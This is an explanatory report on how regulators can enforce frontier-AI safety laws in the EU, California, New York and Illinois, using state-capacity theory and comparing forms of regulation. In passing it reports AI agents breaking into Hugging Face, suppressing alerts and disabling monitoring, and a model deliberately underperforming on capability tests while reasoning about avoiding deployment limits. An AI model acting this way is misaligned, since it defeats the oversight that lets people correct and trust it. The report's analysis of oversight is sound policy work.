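# What a regulator needs in order to enforce safety rules inside AI companies

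## Safety rules for AI developers and the bodies that enforce them

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to assess how their models could cause large-scale harm, take precautions, and report serious incidents to a public authority. These duties are external safety rules because a legislature or regulator sets them and the company cannot drop them at will.

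Much of the conduct that these laws govern happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot see it. Anyone can try a released model, but using it reveals little about how thoroughly the company tested it, which employees could have copied it, or how staff used it in the months before release. A developer makes most of its safety decisions in these internal processes, so a regulator needs a way to find out what happened in order to enforce rules about them.

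### From training run to release

Developers' procedures differ and change often, but they all follow much the same broad sequence. It starts with a plan for how much data and computing power a training run will use. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, already applies at this stage. It covers anyone who has started to train a general model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion).

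During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it turns inputs into outputs. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then turn the raw model into an assistant or an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools and little human direction). The computing power used in this later phase also counts towards the threshold.

Once a model's weights exist, anyone who copies the file containing them has the model, so security is an early safety decision. The company decides which employees can access the weights, from which machines, and whether it would detect a copy leaving the network.

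AI companies test a model during and after training. The company sets thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and runs evaluations to check whether the model has reached them. If it has, the company adds safeguards. Nearly all of this depends on the judgement of the company's own staff, who decide where to set each threshold, how hard to try to draw out an ability, and what to do about a borderline result.

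Staff may then use the model to write code or run experiments long before the public gets it. This is internal deployment, and the state laws treat it separately from release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays in-house for half a year triggers no public report in that time. Internal deployment also needs monitoring. Nobody can read everything that a large number of agents do, so companies rely on logs, automated checks that flag suspicious actions, and people who review the flags. After release, companies have to monitor customers' use in a similar way.

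On paper, the release decision comes last. Someone senior weighs the test results against the safeguards and decides whether to go ahead. SB 53 calls for the same kind of review before a developer uses a model extensively in-house. This is sensible because many of the risks, such as theft of the weights or an agent escaping its limits, can arise before launch.

Developers describe how they handle these steps in a safety framework, a written plan for identifying severe risks and applying safeguards against them. The frameworks began as voluntary. California's legislature found that they were already industry practice among major developers, but that some developers did not report consistently enough to protect the public.

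### What the four laws require

California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share one template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three state laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

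Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. They must also send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from these two duties, but they must still publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.

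Under the framework duty, the state lists the topics and the company writes the content. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, so how much the law demands of a company depends heavily on what the company wrote.

New York and California require frameworks covering the same ten topics, but small differences in wording matter. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks as identical despite this difference. California also lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule for internal-use summaries in place of the quarterly one, while in New York and Illinois the state office has to agree to the alternative.

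The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the state may never learn of a theft that causes no immediate injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test built to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

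The EU's AI Act also covers less advanced models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for authorities or for the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, advises those providers to keep incident records, risk assessments and cybersecurity documentation ready for inspection.

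Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to adopting a safety framework and sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but the Act still binds it.

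| Law | Main duties | Enforcing body | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Most advanced models: assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model, handle incidents | AI Office of the European Commission | 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Safety framework; report on each covered model | AI Office, through the Act | As for the Act |
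| California SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency reports; internal-use summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency receives reports | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

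All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In each state, one body collects the routine filings and the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, brings cases to court. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, reviews incident reports but cannot sue over what it finds in them.

In December 2026, the EU and Californian duties are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are weeks from taking effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The responsible office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has opened its registration portal, and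 the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act covers models that operate even partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Illinois is phasing its law in. The audit duty starts only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the statute sets the same date for the framework.

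Congress could still change this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which is most of what the three laws contain. One of its two sponsors now wants a version that would let stricter state laws survive. California, by contrast, published recommendations on 18 November for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

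### What a regulator learns from a promise

A developer's framework might commit the company to monitoring the AI agents it uses internally and having staff review every suspicious action within a day. This commitment fits the laws, which require a framework to cover the risk that a model used in-house gets round oversight. The risk is realistic. According to Soares, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI development, in July 2026.

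Two companies can publish identical safety commitments but monitor their AI agents very differently, and a regulator that has only their published frameworks cannot see the difference. For example, one company's monitoring software might cover every agent, with engineers taking turns to read the alerts. The other's might cover only the main research cluster, a team facing a deadline might have switched it off for its own jobs, and an alert might have gone unread for eleven days.

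Economists call this information asymmetry, in which one party knows facts that matter to another party who cannot easily get them. Comparing a list of running agents with a list of monitored ones would show that only some agents were monitored. The alert log would show when someone opened each alert, and the change history would show who switched the monitor off. The company holds all of these fairly mundane records, if it kept them.

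The other reporting duties are of limited help because they depend on what the developer notices. In California, the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period can start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that does not monitor its agents discovers less, so it will probably file fewer reports, and a regulator that counted reports would rate it safer than a company that monitors well.

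The internal-use summaries have a similar weakness. The developer does the assessment and writes the summary, and the duty to summarize "any assessment" seems to cover only assessments the company has made. Published frameworks can also have gaps, because a developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, which preserves the evidence for anyone with the power to demand it.

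All three states forbid a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, but they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption could apply to the executives of the second company, who may sincerely believe that monitoring covers everything because nobody told them about March. Information asymmetry exists inside large companies too, so a regulator that questions only senior executives may get an honest answer that is wrong.

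### Three questions about the same rule

People debating AI regulation often fail to distinguish whether a rule is good, whether the company obeys it, and whether the regulator can tell if the company obeys it. The monitoring commitment is a useful example for separating these questions.

People disagree about whether companies should monitor their AI agents and whether the law should require it. Monitoring might catch dangerous behaviour early, but it might also be expensive and miss the most important cases. People also disagree about the state laws as a whole. The think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) treats compulsory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical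 of California's version.

A company can keep or break its promises without anyone checking. It can also follow a pointless rule exactly while neglecting a valuable one.

A regulator's ability to find out whether a developer is following the rules depends on its legal powers, its access to the developer's systems and staff, and the skill of its own people. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that enforcement of SB 53 will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General. The statute also produces incident reports and internal-use summaries, but the developer writes both, so the objection mostly holds.

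Whether firms comply with a rule, whether anyone can tell, and whether the rule is worth having are separate questions, and the distinction matters most when someone cites an enforcement record. If a state brings no cases in the first year of its law, every developer may have kept its commitments, or the state may have had no way to detect violations. Finding out which is true takes regulator capacity, meaning an agency's ability to learn what particular firms do, judge it and change it. That capacity affects whether firms comply and whether anyone can tell, but it doesn't settle whether the rule was worth having.

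## Infrastructural power and state capacity

Sociologists and political scientists have studied the same problem at the scale of whole countries, asking what allows a government to carry out its decisions far from the capital and why some governments do this much better than others. Most of this work is about taxes, armies and schools, but it also describes fairly precisely what an authority needs before its rules change what people do.

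### Two kinds of state power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Mann (1984) distinguishes two senses in which people call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen from Lewis Carroll's Alice books, who can have anyone's head cut off if the person is at hand but has difficulty getting at people once they are out of her sight.

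Modern democracies have the opposite profile. Their leaders cannot kill or expropriate opponents at will, but the tax office can take a share of people's income at source without their consent, which no state could do before about 1850. Since the two kinds of power can vary separately, Mann described four ideal types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
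| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states, which governed through lords, clergy and towns | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, Persia and Assyria, which had their own officials but needed local help | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, approximately |

Mann suspected that even the authoritarian states had traded some of their ability to carry out orders for more freedom to issue them. Neither Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did, although Britain's rulers had far less freedom to command. So giving an authority more freedom to issue orders may not help it carry them out.

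AI regulators in democracies have little despotic power, because they act under statutes and companies can challenge them in court. Legislators who want these regulators to be effective mostly have to build their infrastructural power.

### How states gained reach

Mann lists four techniques that helped states reach into social life. The first is a central division of labour between the state's activities. In his example, an army with separate infantry, cavalry and artillery under one command would normally defeat an army that mixed them up. The second is literacy, which let officials send stable messages across a territory and store a record of legal responsibilities. In Mesopotamia, scribes at temple storehouses used early writing to record who possessed what and who owed what to the community. The third is coinage, weights and measures, which gave people common units guaranteed by the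 state. The fourth is better roads, ships and telegraphs, which moved messages, people and supplies faster.

Without these techniques, even ambitious rulers could not closely govern distant territory. Mann estimates that before Alexander the Great, an army in the Near East could march only about 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies. Emperors could send punitive expeditions further, and the threat of one secured tribute and outward submission, but they depended on local notables for daily government. A regulator that can occasionally impose a large fine but cannot see a company's ordinary work is in a similar position.

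None of the four techniques is specific to the state. Literacy began in Mesopotamian bureaucracies, but by about 1000 BC traders and village priests were helping to develop it. Statistics also started with states and spread to large corporations. States can borrow from companies too. The Soviet state's surveillance and accounting systems, for example, resembled ones that Western companies had pioneered. AI regulators will probably borrow a lot from developers, because developers built the logs, test suites and monitoring software for their own use.

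### Legibility and what it leaves out

The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), called the condition that such techniques create "legibility". A state has to simplify a thing and record it in a standard form before officials can govern it from a distance. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, draws on Scott's examples. The Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames in China from the fourth century BC. To tax land, authorities drew maps that showed each plot and who owed tax on it, replacing local knowledge and overlapping uses.

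Scott also stressed that this process loses information. A map that lists one taxpayer for each plot leaves out the neighbour who has always grazed animals there after the harvest, so an official who works only from the map can abolish that arrangement without knowing it existed.

The American AI laws already simplify in this way. They define a critical safety incident narrowly, leaving out thefts of model weights that haven't hurt anyone yet, which are the thefts the state still has time to act on.

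### What to measure

Researchers who wanted to apply Mann's idea had to decide what to look at. Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, found three approaches in his definitions:

- **The central state's capabilities.** Researchers usually measure these through resources such as money, staff or a regular census, though Soifer warns that capabilities and resources are different things.
- **The state's reach across its territory.** This calls for local evidence on where state institutions are present and where they are missing.
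- **The state's effects on society.** Here researchers look for changes in how people live or think, such as whether state schools altered pupils' sense of nationality.

Soifer treats all three as necessary and suggests multiplying them, so a state that completely lacks one has no infrastructural power. A rich ministry with no local offices would score zero. He admits that the third differs from the other two, because researchers can observe effects only after the state has acted.

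Local evidence is important because national averages can mislead. Soifer's *State Building in Latin America* argues that they conceal how uneven the region's weaker states are. Other researchers count officials on the ground. *State capacity*, a survey on the Broadstreet blog, describes this as measuring "bureaucratic presence", the extent to which local officials can gather information, detect non-compliance and enforce decisions, which is close to what a safety regulator has to do.

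Researchers comparing countries more often use the broader term "state capacity". *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) defines it as the ability to perform a state's core functions and divides it into three dimensions. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue, coercive capacity is the ability to keep order and defend the territory, and administrative capacity is the ability to develop policy, deliver services and regulate commerce. Hanson and Sigman leave out despotic power because they think it describes a political regime and reveals little about what the regime can carry out.

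Nobody can observe capacity directly, so Hanson and Sigman estimated it from 21 indicators covering 1960 to 2015. Their model treats each indicator as a constant, plus a weight times the country's hidden level of capacity, plus an error. They tried one, two and three hidden dimensions, but only the one-dimension version gave stable results. They conclude that the three dimensions of capacity support each other so closely in practice that the data cannot separate them.

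Of the indicators, the World Bank's rating of countries' statistical systems correlated most strongly with the resulting score, at 0.83. The number of police officers per person had almost no correlation with it, at 0.03. This fits the idea that record-keeping is central to state power, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both indicators were among the inputs to the score.

A better check used data from outside the model. Another team had mailed ten letters to false addresses in each of 159 countries and waited for the postal services to return them. Hanson and Sigman found that, after allowing for national income, countries one point higher on their scale (about one standard deviation) returned roughly 21 percentage points more of the letters and returned them 69 days sooner.

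### Resources and power

Lindvall and Teorell (2016) objected to the three dimensions in *State Capacity as Power*, when Hanson and Sigman's work was still a draft. They call the scheme a category mistake because none of the three is capacity itself. Coercion is an instrument that a state uses, good administration is a resource that makes instruments work better, and extraction is a way of getting more resources.

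One definition of state capacity starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. It defines state capacity as the strength of the causal link between a government's policies and the results it intends. Revenue, skilled staff and information can strengthen that link, but a government can have all three and still fail to change anyone's behaviour. For example, a regulator would gain very little power by hiring fifty engineers if it never let them open a developer's logs.

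Lindvall and Teorell also explain why punishment needs information. A threat works on a person who would rather disobey if

benefit of obeying > benefit of disobeying − cost of punishment.

The state can punish disobedience only if it can tell who disobeyed, so they conclude that coercion fails where officials cannot observe the result. Their formula does not include the probability of detection, but it can be added. For a company that weighs only expected costs, a $10 million fine with a one-in-twenty chance of detection amounts to $500,000. Better records could raise that figure by making detection more likely, even if the fine stayed the same.

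The objection is right about the concept but hard to apply, because causal effects cannot be observed directly. Lindvall and Teorell therefore recommend measuring resources after all, provided they are known to increase capacity. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016), a team that includes both of them, consider information the most important resource and measure it by whether a state has a census, a permanent statistical agency and statistical yearbooks. Hardly anyone can yet say which resources increase an AI regulator's capacity, since the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models date only from August 2026. Staff numbers and budgets are worth recording, but they cannot show that a regulator is effective.

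### From a territory to a company

Hadfield has already applied the idea of legibility to AI developers. She argues that governments cannot regulate what they cannot see, and she proposes a register. The rest of the application to AI below is an inference that combines her proposal with Mann's techniques, and nobody has tested it on an AI regulator.

In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed that developers register their most advanced models with a national office before deploying them in the country. Developers would report each model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. Registration would not require a model to pass any test. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work.

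Hadfield's duty depends on deployment, so a model still in training or used only by the developer's staff could stay off the register. The first inferred step is to cover training runs as well. President Biden's 2023 executive order is a partial precedent, since it required developers to inform the government when they were training a model above a certain size. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025. Each run would also need a permanent number, like a car's identification number, so that later documents could refer to it.

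**Standard incident formats** would make reports from different companies comparable, as standard weights and measures did for traded goods. If one company files a single report when 300 agents misbehave together and another files 300, a regulator cannot compare their totals. A common form would define what counts as one incident. It would also record the model's registration number and when the event began, when the monitoring software flagged it and when a person read the alert. In the earlier example of an alert that went unread for eleven days, the last two entries would have shown the delay. Scott's warning applies here too, so the form would need space for events that fit none of its categories.

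**Record-keeping duties.** A company can fill in the form only if it kept the information. The state laws require companies to keep unredacted safety frameworks for five years, but these show only what a company planned to do. A further legal duty would have to specify which records of the company's actions to keep, such as the agent lists and change history in the earlier monitoring example, and for how long. Engineers already keep many such logs to find faults, but perhaps only for weeks, and in formats that suit only their own tools.

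**A regulator needs officials who can interpret its records.** Without them, it would learn little from even a complete archive. Lindvall and Teorell point out that states have to build skilled administrations over time and cannot create them quickly with money alone. This point also comes partly from Hadfield, who wants the registry's staff to develop their expertise by working with the disclosures.

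Mann's division of labour also depends on central coordination. In California, different officials receive the reports and bring the lawsuits, so this division will add to the state's reach only if the people who read the reports pass the worrying ones to the lawyers.

The four steps depend on each other roughly as Soifer's multiplication implies. Without a register, officials may not know that a model exists. If they have a register but lack either records or skilled readers, they know which models exist but must rely on the developer's account for everything else.

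### How far the comparison holds

Mann argues that the state differs from every other powerful group because its authority extends from a centre to a territorial border. Companies are not organized by territory; in Mann's example, General Motors rules the assembly of cars rather than the area around Detroit. A frontier developer can likewise train a model in one country, employ the researchers in another and sell access everywhere.

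Hadfield's check by customers is a reasonable answer to part of this problem, because it uses control over a national market to reach a foreign developer. It does not reach models that a company deploys only internally, since these have no customers. To regulate those, a regulator would need some other connection to the company, such as an office or a data centre on its territory.

For a regulator, reaching every team, computing cluster and model inside a company would be the equivalent of a state reaching its distant provinces. The theory gives limited help here because, as Soifer noted, researchers had studied how a state's reach varies across parts of society far less than how it varies across territory. Companies are also easier to reorganize than provinces, so a developer could move risky work to a team or a type of model that the reporting rules do not cover, possibly for ordinary business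 reasons rather than to hide it.

Another difference is that a regulator of frontier AI oversees only a few companies, and any model it misses could be the one that causes harm. A census, by contrast, can miss some households and still be useful for planning schools. Hanson and Sigman used more than 94,000 data points to estimate state capacity, while an AI regulator may see only a handful of serious incidents a year, too few to estimate its effect on developers statistically.

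Mann thought that capitalist democracies had strong infrastructural power over individuals and weaker groups but feeble power over dominant ones. The largest AI developers are much closer to the dominant groups, so a state's success in taxing wages is poor evidence that one of its agencies can supervise them.

Infrastructural power also runs in both directions between state and society. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) describes it as reciprocal because it can benefit companies and civil society as well as the state, but warns that governments can use it for despotic ends, especially in wartime. Lindvall and Teorell also depict power running both ways, and think a free society can have a very capable state as long as society's power over the state is equally strong.

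A system of registers and reports would let regulators and developers influence each other. Hadfield notes that a regulator could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Without a right to a hearing or an appeal, that would come close to despotic power. Regular contact would also let developers correct officials' mistakes and explain which requirements were unworkable. But developers could also influence which incidents they must report, and officials who rely on a company's engineers to interpret its logs may come to share the engineers' view of what is normal. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator begins to serve the firms it oversees.

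Confidentiality makes that risk harder for outsiders to spot. Hadfield would keep the register confidential between developers and the government, partly because it includes commercial secrets, and would leave public transparency to separate laws. If legislators created the register without those laws, developers would have a regular channel to the regulator, and the public would have no way to check how either side used it.

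## How the form of a rule decides what the regulator must see

Good records let a regulator see inside a company, but how much it needs to see depends on the form of the rule. Legislators who want developers to monitor their internal AI agents could write that duty in at least five ways. The wording and figures below are invented for illustration.

| Form of rule | How the monitoring duty might read |
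|---|---|
| Prescribed method | Run a specified type of monitoring software on every internal agent, and have a person open each alert within 24 hours |
| Measured result | Detect at least 95% of unauthorized actions within an hour |
| Management-based regulation | Work out how internal agents could cause severe harm, write a plan for monitoring them, and follow it |
| Disclosure | Publish how the company monitors its agents and what share of them the monitoring covers |
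| Prior approval | Do not use agents internally on a large scale until the regulator accepts evidence that the monitoring works |

### Prescribed methods

Some rules specify what a firm must install or do. US law, for example, requires oil tankers to have double hulls. An inspector can check for the second hull without estimating how likely the ship is to spill oil, so regulators usually need the least expertise to enforce this kind of rule.

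For AI agents, an inspector would need the agent lists and alert logs from the earlier example, but wouldn't have to judge which alerts mattered.

Companies can game such a rule by following its letter. Staff could open every alert within 24 hours and close it unread. Companies could also exploit the definition of an agent. OpenAI wrote in its February 2026 safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, that its monitoring ran over all internal use of Codex "using standard scaffolds". A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools, so an engineer who built an unusual one might not be monitored. The monitoring was also asynchronous, meaning it could flag an action but not block it. This system would still comply with a rule that simply required "monitoring".

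Prescribed methods can also go out of date, because software that satisfies a rule one year might not control the next year's agents. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the state's claim that OpenAI reported in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Measured results

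A rule can instead set a result and let the firm choose how to reach it, so the firm can look for the cheapest way. This works well for something like chimney smoke, which a regulator can measure without understanding the factory.

Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of a company's monitoring. A company with poor monitoring will probably get through most years without one, so a clean record shows very little. A regulator would need a substitute, such as the share of deliberately planted unauthorized actions that the monitor catches. If the monitor caught all of 300 independent test actions, the regulator could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of actions of that kind. The regulator would still know little about how well the monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant.

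The choice of test cases also affects the score. OpenAI used deliberately difficult examples to test the software that checks customers' conversations for dangerous cyber content. The software caught 88.8% of the model responses that it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. The same software might meet a 95% target on easier examples. A company could also meet the target by flagging nearly everything, which would leave its reviewers with more alerts than they could read.

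A firm can cheat on a measured result. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. An AI model might cheat on a test without the company's help. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests of its abilities, and that in some cases it reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. A regulator that relied on test scores would therefore also need records of how models behave in ordinary use.

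### Management-based regulation

Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for and manage a risk, without specifying the method or the result. Since the 1990s, for example, US meat plants have had to identify the steps where contamination could occur, set limits for each step and keep records of their checks.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when this form of rule makes sense. A government can prescribe one method if firms are similar, or set a target if it can measure results. Management-based rules suit the remaining case, where firms differ and results are hard to measure. Firms know their own operations better than any official does, so the law requires them to use that knowledge.

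AI fairly clearly meets the measurement condition, because severe harms are rare and the substitute tests are unreliable. It less clearly meets the condition about differences between firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten US companies at the frontier, and these companies build broadly similar products. But each company changes its methods quickly, which makes detailed rules hard to write in much the same way that differences between firms would.

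The best form of rule also varies between duties. All companies need to stop people from stealing model weights, so prescribed methods may work for security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that security duties could become stricter and more codified over time, and points to five security levels from the research organization RAND. A law on monitoring AI agents could require companies to monitor every agent and keep the logs, while leaving each company to plan how to detect bad behaviour.

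Under a management-based rule, the evidence of compliance is the plan, the analysis behind it and the records of what staff did. A regulator has to judge both whether the plan is adequate and whether the company followed it. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged that officials who cannot specify a good method or measure a good result may also struggle to recognize good management. Enforcing a management-based law takes a lot of knowledge about the technology, even though legislators can write one without knowing much about it.

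A company can get around this form of rule by writing a plan so loose that nothing would break it, or by weakening the plan later. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points.

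*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed a stronger version called "enforced self-regulation". Each company writes its own rules and submits them to the regulator, which can approve them or send them back. The company's compliance staff then enforce the rules, and the regulator checks that those staff are independent and effective. Breaking an approved rule is against the law.

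SB 53 includes the last part of this arrangement but not approval, so no official has to agree beforehand that a framework is adequate. An approval step would force someone at the regulator to read the monitoring plan closely while the company could still change it. It would also let both sides settle what unclear phrases mean.

In *The Open Corporation*, Parker (2002) shifts attention from a company's rules to its ability to find and correct its own failures. A regulator following this approach would want to know when the company last checked for unmonitored agents, what it found and what it changed. A company that had found and fixed forty gaps might deserve more trust than one that had never looked. The evidence would come from internal reviews, which staff may write less candidly if they expect a regulator to use them in court.

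### Do firms carry out their own plans?

Some of the best evidence on management-based rules comes from pollution control. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied laws in 14 US states that required manufacturing plants to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. She compared changes at plants under these laws with changes at plants elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants. The laws were associated with a fall of roughly 30% in reported releases, but the effect lasted only about six years, perhaps because plants ran out of cheap improvements.

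Some of these laws were weak. Massachusetts, for example, required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out. If planning alone reduced pollution, a law that also requires a company to follow its plan could reduce it more. But the states that adopted the laws may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture. The plants also reported their own releases, and only for chemicals above certain quantities, so a plant could drop out of the figures while still polluting.

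Bennear could do this study because US plants already reported their releases, in pounds, to a national inventory. AI developers have no equivalent unit for measuring safety, so nobody could run the same study on their frameworks.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when firms keep their promises to police themselves. The study tracked US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using data from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to self-policing under a federal programme that reduced penalties for firms that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

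These findings are correlations, and regulators do not choose at random which facilities to watch. Still, the finding on surveillance counts against replacing inspection with safety frameworks, since the promises worked best alongside inspection. The finding about threats is harder to apply to AI, because the law now requires every large developer in California to write a framework.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) gives a more pessimistic account, based on a survey of 346 organizations, of how employers responded to US civil rights law after 1964. The law was unclear about what counted as compliance and was weakly enforced, so employers created visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. An employer could have these without making hiring or promotion fairer.

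Courts then began to accept the signs as evidence, so employers had in effect helped to define the law that governed them. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without examining whether they worked.

Bennear's results show that mandatory planning can change what firms do, so Edelman's account does not fit every such law. But AI safety frameworks are currently closer to what Edelman describes, because the standards are vague, there is no common measure of results, and regulators have barely begun to inspect. A regulator that saw only a developer's framework, safety committee and monitoring policy would see what a company can most easily create for show.

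### The dispute over OpenAI's framework

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and classified it as "High" for cybersecurity, its framework's level for models that could remove existing limits on large-scale cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

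The disagreement is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models at the High level, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The neighbouring risk column describes models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

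OpenAI said it had intended to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. In its safety report on the model, it conceded that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The safeguards column favours the Midas Project's reading, but the description of the risk makes OpenAI's reading possible.

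Even on OpenAI's reading, the company complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust test for this ability and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The evidence in its safety report is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyber operations, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Neither result directly measures long-range autonomy as the framework defines it.

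OpenAI also acknowledged that its after-the-fact monitoring of internal agents would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report the framework describes. If the framework did require the extra safeguards, this monitoring alone could not have met the requirement.

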